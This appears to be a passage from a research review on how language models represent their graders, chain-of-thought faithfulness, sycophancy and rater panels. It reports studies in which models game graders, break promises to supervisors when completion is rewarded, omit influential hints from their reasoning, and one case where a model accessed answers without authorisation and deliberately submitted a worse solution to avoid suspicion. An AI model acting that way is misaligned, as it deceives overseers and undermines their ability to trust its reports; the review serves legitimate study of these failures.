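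The mechanism claim would be more plausible if models represented their judges. A *linear probe* is one way to look for this. Researchers run a model on prompts from tests and on prompts from ordinary use, average its internal activity for each kind, and take the difference between the averages as a direction. They can then measure how far any new prompt moves the model's activity in that direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes 480 such probes, one for each of six datasets at each of a model's 80 layers.

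*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied probes to six open-weight models. In every model, the best probe separated test prompts from ordinary ones clearly better than chance. The models rarely mentioned being tested, and a judge model found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of their outputs. Adding the probe's direction to a model's internal activity made the model mention being tested more often.

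This is weak evidence that the models represent a judge. The test prompts included school mathematics problems and the ordinary ones came from chat logs, so a model could tell them apart without representing an examiner. In the Olmo models, the separation was already present in the base model, before any training on approval. Even a model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily represent what the examiner would approve of.

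Evidence about graders in particular comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), published by OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied saved versions of o3 from reinforcement learning before any safety training. They use *metagaming* for reasoning about scoring or oversight that goes beyond the task's scenario, such as wondering about hidden tests that the prompt never mentions. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training had included no alignment tasks. Broader metagaming also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because metagaming rose even in a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

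A model can write about graders without acting on what it writes, and act on beliefs that it never writes down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs and watched the behaviour:

1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, implying that the grader prefers one style of code and that another party, such as users, prefers the opposite style.
2. They wrote a second set with the two preferences swapped.
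3. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each style appeared. If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model sides with the grader.

The opposing party is included because, in early trials, models given documents about only one party's preference tended to infer that the party they cared about shared that preference.

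Højmark and colleagues applied this to four saved versions of o3 from the same training run. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training.

They then tried it on honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set reversed this. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40%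 and 24%. (The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading any documents, so the large change came from learning that honesty scores well.)

These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it worked reliably. But they checked several other explanations for the trend, such as later versions absorbing documents better, and found none that accounted for it. They also review Anthropic's findings on newer models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests the representation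 had helped it score well.

Selection and anticipation can therefore both shape the same model. Training may first reinforce habits that happen to score well, and later reinforce a general habit of working out what the grader will reward.

### How far to read the human findings into models

The honesty experiment closely resembles one of Tetlock's predictions, that people who know an audience's views will move towards them. Late versions of o3 moved towards the views they attributed to a grader. If models can conform as people do, perhaps they can also become self-critical, as people do, when the audience's views are unknown.

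None of these studies tested that half of the analogy, and the closest examples aren't encouraging. In one test, OpenAI gave o3 an impossible programming task, and o3 considered whether hidden tests would catch the method it had used to get round the requirements. Like the accountable participants, it anticipated a critic, but it did so to get past the critic. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, in which a model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

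People also disagree about how much of models' everyday behaviour involves a grader at all. A 2026 post on LessWrong, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that the familiar faults look like reflexes in ordinary use. Claude Opus readily accepts that a user dislikes work that only appears successful, but keeps producing it. A model trying to please even a gullible judge should be able to adapt. One of the researchers behind the work on metagaming replied that the experiments on o3 show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. The post's author already accepted this, and said that the balance between the two depends on context.

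The evidence from deployed models fits that answer reasonably well. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. On the tests, safety training had uneven effects. From the late version of o3 to the released one, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% on a task about falsifying logs, hardly changed on the impossible programming task, and rose from 23.5% to 54.5% on a task where a high score would block the model's deployment. These figures count only what the models wrote, and the researchers say they can't yet tell whether metagaming fell on the log task because the model's motives improved or just because it mentioned the grader less.

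A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed, without knowing exactly how companies train their models, that models learn most of their helpful behaviour from complex graders and realistic prompts. When a model can't easily work out what earns the reward, doing what the user reasonably wants may be the simplest way to score well. This is the incentive claim, and it doesn't require the model to feel anything about being judged.

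If a model does represent its grader, though, the incentive claim applies in fewer cases. Raters who reward soundness can make sound reasoning the best policy when the model expects to be graded, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model lacks that incentive when it thinks nobody is grading. A model with sound habits would keep them in either case. So the difference between the two models matters to a supervisor even if they get the same scores.

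The method used on o3 could also test the mechanism claim directly. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents saying that the grader favours a particular conclusion, and another on documents saying that the grader wants accuracy and that its opinions are unpredictable. If the mechanism carries over, the second copy should raise more objections to its own view and get more answers right.

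## Getting the reasoning before the answer is fixed

In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, people's notes were more balanced if they wrote them before taking a stand. The obvious counterpart for a language model is to write its reasoning before its answer. But a loan officer who answers to a credit committee could do three different things "before":

- She hears about the review before she opens the applicant's file.
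- She weighs the reasons for and against before she decides.
- She fills in the box for reasons before the box for her decision.

A form can only enforce the order in which people fill in its boxes. Someone who disliked the applicant on sight can complete it from top to bottom and still be defending a decision they had already made.

A developer can easily mention a review at the top of a prompt or require reasoning text before the answer, but neither step guarantees that the answer is still undecided when the model starts to write.

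### Answers settled before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used linear probes to predict the final answers of five small models from the models' internal activity just before reasoning began. Each question had two possible answers; one example asked whether a sentence about a footballer was plausible. The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

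The probes scored above 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sport. They scored lowest on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where reasoning tended to help most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

A probe could predict the answer correctly even before the answer is fixed, because it might pick up whatever makes that answer right and the reasoning then reach the same answer independently. So Cox and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with three dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this changed at most 20% of the answers.

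They then pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer as they wrote. This often reversed correct answers, and did so more often than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction. One model, pushed towards calling a sentence plausible, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the models stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. These results are weaker evidence of early commitment than they look, because the push continued through both the reasoning and the answer. They do show that small models will invent premises for an answer forced on them. In a reasoning model, the same method reversed few answers.

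*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared three ways of guessing the final answer partway through the reasoning: using a probe, interrupting the model and making it answer, and having a second model read the text so far. On MMLU, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the interruption could often identify the answer near the start, long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved roughly together, particularly for DeepSeek-R1.

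Some of the visible hesitation was genuine, since backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe also detected a large change in the model's confidence. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found that smaller models committed to an answer early in under 5% of cases when generating their reasoning. These results are compatible if early commitment happens mostly on questions that models can answer without working through them.

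Settling on an answer before reasoning may do little harm on easy questions, since the quick answer is usually right. It is more worrying when the quick answer is wrong for a systematic reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) describes four models that judged sources by how methodical they sounded and ignored whether the sources' statistics were possible. The bias was there before the reasoning began, and switching reasoning on didn't correct it.

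The most direct test of keeping an answer open comes from diffusion language models, which can fill in a passage out of order and so can fix the answer while much of the reasoning above it is still blank. In *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026), one such model, LLaDA-8B, got 86.7% of a controlled task right without intervention and 90.0% when the researchers stopped it from fixing the answer until late in the process. Delaying a piece of the reasoning instead gave 87.5%, so most of the gain came from delaying the answer specifically. The gain is small, but the researchers changed when the answer was fixed without changing its position in the text.

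### Planting a hint

Most supervisors can't inspect a model's internal activity, but they can plant an influence in the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for instance by adding an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. The additions systematically shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

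The usual version of the test now has four steps:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

Anthropic applied this to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, when a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a supervisor can't treat length as a sign of candour. Reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

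Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In the 10,276 cases where a model followed the hint, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning presented the conclusion as dependent on the hint. The second counted any phrase typical of the hint as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models.

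| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, phrase search then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

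Nearly all of the reasoning texts mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases Claude didn't think the text presented the professor's opinion as a reason for the conclusion. A model might note the opinion, set it aside, and then present its agreement as independent. The two influences that Claude found models least likely to acknowledge, an earlier answer and an authority's view, resemble the two that distorted people's reasoning in Tetlock's experiments.

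These rates depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. For DeepSeek-R1, Young got 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the studies. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a supervisor would do better to compare several models under the same test.

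Zaman and Srivastava object to the whole approach in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, arguing that it treats incomplete accounts as unfaithful. Any short description of a large computation has to leave things out. On multi-step questions, other faithfulness tests passed many of the reasoning texts that the hint test had failed, including more than half in some models.

Some omissions do seem harmless. Young cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If a helpful hint led the model to a solution whose steps hold up, a rater loses little by not hearing about it. But the hints in Young's test led models to wrong answers. A rater who doesn't know about the professor has to find the error without knowing where it came from, and the reasoning offers other grounds for believing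 it. I would therefore

 count an omission against a model mainly when the unmentioned influence made its answer worse.

Planted hints also can't reveal faults that arise without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined solutions in which models had taken illogical shortcuts unprompted. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions in a separate session, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 that contained a human-confirmed error. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of such errors. But Claude also flagged 40 of the other 56 solutions, so flagging all 13 is only modest evidence of awareness.

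### Cutting and altering the reasoning

A second kind of test changes the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model an algebra question in which 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% own at least four. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20% and let it continue. It arrived at 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the answer evidently depended on the written steps.

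They also cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for an answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions. But an answer can depend on reasoning without being any better for it. Answers to a set of logic questions depended on the reasoning more than answers in any other task except algebra, yet accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

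Garcia found a flaw in many tests of this kind. Worked solutions often end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model can copy that line without using the steps above it. When Garcia altered the last third of solutions to school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. With the answer line removed, the same change lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Models with about seven billion parameters got almost no problems right when given correct working followed by a wrong answer line, while a model with 32 billion followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time.

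The test with the televisions is less vulnerable to this problem because the model rewrote everything after the mistake, including its conclusion. A supervisor running a simpler version should at least remove the answer line and check how often the model answers correctly without reasoning.

Developers can also make the answer depend more on the written steps. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) tested splitting a question into smaller ones, which the model answers separately before combining the results. Of the methods compared, decomposition made models change their final answer most often when the researchers corrupted the reasoning. The method requires extra calls to the model and suits only questions that can be split cleanly.

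### Reasoning first, and what it costs

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares several orders of reasoning and answering on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the model is asked whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the model is asked whether to stop them. A model that answers "no" to both lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues call this omission bias and measured it in eight models on 218 pairs of questions.

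| Instruction | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer tentatively, give the strongest opposite case, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Answer tentatively, imagine the reversed situation, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

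Reasoning first made the models more consistent, although part of the fall in double "no" answers came from a rise in double "yes" answers. (Consistency isn't the same as correctness here. Someone who thinks that causing a death is worse than allowing one could defend two "no" answers.)

Surprisingly, asking for the strongest opposing case made the bias worse in six of the eight models. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tentative answer was often a premature "no", which the later reasoning rationalised. If so, the models did something like defensive bolstering, even without an audience. The amount of reasoning doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the models that stated a principle also wrote only one sentence before turning to the question. But one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, became far more biased even when it stated a principle first.

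So a developer who wants an objection should probably ask for it before the model gives any answer, even a provisional one. Lee and colleagues didn't test that order, but *SWAY* (2026) describes a prompt that uses it. The model identifies what the user seems to believe, considers what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite, reasons from general knowledge, and only then answers. A single objection adds little delay, because it is perhaps a sentence or two of output. The SWAY prompt takes more compute, because it puts ten worked examples before every question.

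Full reasoning costs much more. Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026), in *Post-Reasoning*, cite work in which reasoning models used about ten times as many tokens without reliably doing better. The delay varies a lot:

- GPT-5 took a median of 0.9 seconds to begin its reply at the lowest reasoning effort and 22.3 seconds at the highest, in one of the scenarios in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026).
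- On financial questions in *FinRetrieval* (2026), reasoning made OpenAI's model take 3.2 times as long, but Claude and Google's model only about 1.2 times as long.
- On eye charts, Grok's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 96.6% with reasoning, while its median time rose from 8 to 85 seconds. GPT went from 97.0% in 70 seconds to 93.3% in 104, according to *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026).

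GPT's result is not an outlier. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models did worse than their non-reasoning counterparts on one test of understanding other people's minds and better on another. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) finds that where reasoning does help, its returns diminish, and they do so sooner on school mathematics than on competition problems.

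A developer can save some compute by stopping the model once its answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues used their probe to do this, and cut tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. But the supervisor may then miss a mistake that the remaining text would have exposed.

### Explanations written afterwards

Sin and colleagues instead told models to state the answer immediately and then justify it. This improved accuracy over asking for the answer alone in 99 of 117 combinations of model and test. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 19.8% to 28.7% on one set of school competition problems, but most gains were only a few percentage points.

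The justification can't have caused the improvement, because the model hadn't written it yet, so the instruction itself must have changed the answer. This looks somewhat like telling people in advance that they will have to defend a judgment, but the instruction might just as well steer the model towards the kind of text in which careful answers are common. Sin and colleagues' main experiments don't compare this method with reasoning first, so they don't justify giving up the usual order. They do show an improvement that takes little extra computation, and almost none if the developer cuts the model off after the answer, which makes the method useful when there is no time to reason.

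If the model does write the justification, the supervisor has to decide whether to score it. A single score for the answer and its explanation lets a good defence make up for a bad answer, as it did with the cinema program. A final explanation is also a poor record of what produced the answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

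One option is to score the explanation separately, for clarity and for agreement with the reasoning text, and to hide it from whoever scores the answer. This requires a second verdict for each response and can make the verdict on the answer less accurate, since people in Palod and colleagues' experiment accepted right answers more often when a defence came with them. The other option is to leave the explanation unscored, which avoids the second verdict but gives the model no incentive to explain itself clearly. This is probably the better choice for answers that a rater can check without help, such as a sum or a quotation. When the rater needs the explanation to follow the answer, hiding it isn't practical, and the supervisor has to rely on raters who can tell a persuasive defence from a sound one.

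## Hiding the rater's views and varying the raters

Raters may approve a bad answer because it suits their own opinions, or because it exploits a weakness that every rater has. Hiding raters' opinions and mixing different raters can only help when the problem is personal. To see why, split each score into three parts:

score = soundness + shared bias + personal bias

Soundness is the score a judge who made no mistakes would give. *Shared bias* is the average error of all the raters in use, and *personal bias* is the difference between one rater's error and that average. Personal biases average to zero across the whole pool.

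Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe rate answers about whether a vitamin supplement prevents colds. The sound answer explains that the evidence is weak. Another praises the supplement. This pleases Ana, who takes it every day, but not Ben or Chloe. A third cites five impressive studies that nobody has time to look up.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
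| Tailored to Ana | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Impressive studies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

If the prompt identifies Ana as the rater, the tailored answer scores 0.2 higher than the sound one. If the rater is hidden and each rater is equally likely, it scores 0.13 lower on average. In the idealised account from Shapira and colleagues, with β again at 10, training would raise the tailored answer from 10% to 45% of the model's answers with Ana identified, and cut it to about 3% with the rater hidden. The answer with the impressive studies scores 0.1 higher than the sound one in both cases, and would rise from 10% to about 23%.

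The rater's views don't have to be hidden perfectly. If the model thinks Ana will be the rater with probability p, the tailored answer scores 0.4 + 0.5p on average, so it beats the sound answer only if p exceeds 0.6. The choice of raters matters more. If Ben also took the supplement and gave the tailored answer 0.9, half of Ana's personal bias would become shared bias, and the answer's mean score would be 0.73, enough to win even when the rater is hidden.

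Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse the same split for a panel of J judges who choose the best of K candidate answers. The variance of the panel's average error is

v = V(shared) + V(personal) / J

If very large errors are rare, the panel's choice falls short of the best candidate by at most 2√(2v log K) on average. If the shared and personal variances are equal, moving from one judge to four lowers this limit by 21%, and an unlimited number of judges would lower it by 29%. But raising the number of candidates, K, from 4 to 32 increases the limit by 58%, so a model that searches harder for high scores can easily cancel the benefit of the extra judges.

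They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal shared bias. The table would look the same if the third answer really were as good as its score. A supervisor who sees three raters agree therefore needs evidence from outside the panel to know whether they are right.

### How strongly raters reward agreement

A prompt usually reveals the most about the rater when the rater is also the user. On Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, people vote on answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. An opinion in such a prompt is the rater's own, or one the rater has been asked to adopt, so hiding the rater's name would not hide the opinion from the model.

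Agreement does seem to win some extra approval. Sharma and colleagues estimated in 2023, from about 15,000 comparisons, that matching the user's beliefs raises an answer's chance of being preferred by about 6%, according to *PARROT* (2025). Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked when this happens. They had a model grade how far each answer in three datasets validated the user's claim, and label whether the claim was valid. (The grader's judgments on whether agreement was inappropriate matched people's about 92% of the time.)

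| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

*Gaps are in percentage points.*

Much of this preference is harmless, because raters ought to prefer an answer that agrees with a valid claim. But Arena voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims by 23.4 points, which is worrying. Annotators for Community Alignment, who were recruited in five countries to capture diverse values, had a slight preference against agreeing with such claims. The difference could come from the varied raters or from the datasets' different prompts and instructions, and this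 comparison can't separate those causes.

Changing the raters may also come too late to prevent much sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be afterward. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. For example, Tülu 3 sided with the user's opinion 84.8% of the time before preference training and 92.0% after it, while SmolLM3 stayed at 91.8%.

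These were small models, with at most eight billion parameters. Many of the example answers they learned from came from larger models that had already been through preference training, so raters' biases could have entered indirectly. Still, developers who perfect the panel but leave the example answers unchanged will probably see less benefit than they expect.

### Removing cues to the user's opinion

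When an assistant stores a profile of the user, the developer can leave it out of the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a short description of a fictional user, followed by a message from that user inviting agreement. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were apparently responding to the match between the profile and the message. Putting a long run of unrelated science and coding questions after the matching profile reduced the increase to 2.42 points.

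Leaving out the profile can make answers about diet or exercise worse, because good ones may depend on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest excluding profiles when the task calls for factual correction, which seems a reasonable compromise if the system can recognise such tasks.

The question itself often contains the user's opinion. In *SWAY*'s tests, simply telling a model to disregard that opinion did little or backfired, and it helped least when the user sounded most certain. A counterfactual prompt, which has the model consider the opposite assumption first, brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, though Claude Haiku overcorrected on some questions and leaned against the user.

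*Consistency training* tries to build the same indifference into the model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, describe a version with three steps:

1. The model answers a question without any opinion in the prompt.
2. The developer adds a sentence in which the user favours a wrong answer.
3. Training makes the model more likely to give its original answer to the altered prompt.

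Training models to keep their original answers when a wrong suggestion is added to the prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller Google models better at resisting such suggestions, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary exam questions. The method needs no raters, since the model's own answers serve as the targets. But if the original answer was wrong, the model learns to repeat it.

Ignoring users is also harmful when they are right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of the method, then tested them with suggestions of both correct and wrong answers. On questions that the models couldn't answer unaided, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The effect also depended on the suggestion's position. In training, the suggestion came before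 the question. When Gupta and colleagues moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions.

The models had apparently learned to give a familiar kind of sentence less weight rather than to judge whether the user had a point. Some *consistency training* methods can make matters worse. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that methods which reliably suppressed reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring, consistently amplified sycophancy. Developers should test a method with correct suggestions, and with suggestions in new places, before relying on it.

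### Random raters, panels and the lowest score

If the prompt doesn't identify the rater, sending each answer to one randomly chosen rater is enough to remove the advantage of tailoring answers to individual raters. A standard reward model has a similar effect when developers train it on all the raters' verdicts together. It learns roughly their average opinion, and would score the answer tailored to Ana at about 0.57. Through repeated scoring, the model that writes the answers will eventually learn what the raters like on average, but it can't learn which rater will score its next answer.

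Random assignment fails if the work reveals who the rater is. Suppose a hospital sends all questions about supplements to Ana because she knows most about them. The topic then identifies her as reliably as her name would. The supervisor could split those questions between Ana and a second specialist, preferably one who doesn't take supplements.

A panel has several people score the same answer, which reduces noise. The supervisor must then choose how to combine the scores. Taking the lowest score instead of the mean lowers the scores of tailored answers. The answer for Ana, for example, falls from 0.57 to 0.4. The choice doesn't affect the answer with the impressive studies, which everyone scores at 0.8.

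Using the lowest score also favours vague answers. Suppose a definite, sound answer gets 0.9 from Ben and Chloe but 0.2 from Ana, who dislikes its conclusion, while a vague answer gets 0.6 from all three. The definite answer has the higher mean, 0.67 against 0.60, but its lowest score is 0.2 against the vague answer's 0.6. If a second rater also disliked the conclusion and gave 0.2, the vague answer would have the higher mean too. A supervisor can reduce this problem by asking raters to mark down answers that are less definite than the evidence allows, though this relies on raters knowing how definite the evidence is.

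The choice between these rules may matter less than we would expect from the arithmetic. Afrin and Shihab used five judge models to pick the best of 32 solutions that a small model wrote for each of 120 school mathematics problems. Ranking solutions by their mean score led to a correct pick 10.0% of the time, and ranking them by the lowest score from any judge did so 10.8% of the time, against 7.5% for the single judge that had looked best on earlier problems. None of the more elaborate rules clearly beat the mean. With so few problems and so few correct solutions, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. A model also has little to gain from being vague in mathematics.

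### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applied the same idea to reward models, exploring the use of several of them together so that one reward model's mistake would count for less. *Overoptimization* happens when training against a single reward model goes too far. The score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving, because the model has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

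*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared two ways of varying the reward models in an ensemble. Some ensembles varied only the random seed for the final stage of training on preferences, while others also varied the pretraining seed. Both did better than a single reward model, and varying the pretraining seed helped more. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because in some cases all the reward models made similar errors.

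The split predicts that limit. Reward models trained on the same human verdicts will tend to reproduce the errors those humans shared. Averaging the models can remove mistakes that one model made in learning the verdicts, but not mistakes in the verdicts themselves. If the impressive studies misled Ana, Ben and Chloe, five reward models trained on their scores would probably make the same mistake.

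Averaging produced a modest gain in the more recent test. Afrin and Shihab's panel of five judges raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with using one judge at a time, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The panel more clearly reduced how much the judges overrated their chosen answer.

### Correlated errors among model judges

Many developers now use general-purpose language models as judges, and it seems natural to combine models from rival companies. How much this adds depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that they are worth:

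n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with ρ = 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges can't raise that above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. If the judges' errors all have the same variance, ρ is also the proportion of that variance that they share.

| Panel | Judges | ρ | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families, on whether one sentence follows from another | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
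| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| Model and prompt combinations, on labelling products | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The top row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine judges on 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

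The next three rows are from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which judges picked the better of two answers. The three frontier models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using frontier models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open one was only 0.07.

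Adding many weak judges to a panel of strong ones gives a supervisor more independent votes, but not necessarily a better verdict. On one dataset, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, against 67.3% for the six frontier models alone. On the other, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier models in the table. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule with a small set of trusted examples, and a supervisor could use the same set to decide which judges to include.

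Studies also disagree on whether a panel outperforms the best single judge. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or beat the panel, scoring 84.2% on one set of sentences against the panel's 77.7%. But the panel in *SynthAVE* (2026), the source of the bottom row, beat all of its members. A supervisor also needs some correct answers to tell which judge is best.

People may be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on each item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. However, the study counted whatever most of the 100 people chose as the correct label, so a mistake that most people make would count as the right answer. The method can't detect this kind of shared bias, so the estimate probably overstates how independent people are.

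All these figures measure mistakes on ordinary test questions. A model in training produces more of whatever answers its judges overrate, so the whole panel may overrate its answers more often than it did in these tests.

### Published standards and real disagreement

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave. If raters apply those standards, the standards aren't hidden, and it would be odd to hide them. A model can't easily learn to meet a requirement that its raters apply inconsistently, and users have an interest in knowing the requirements.

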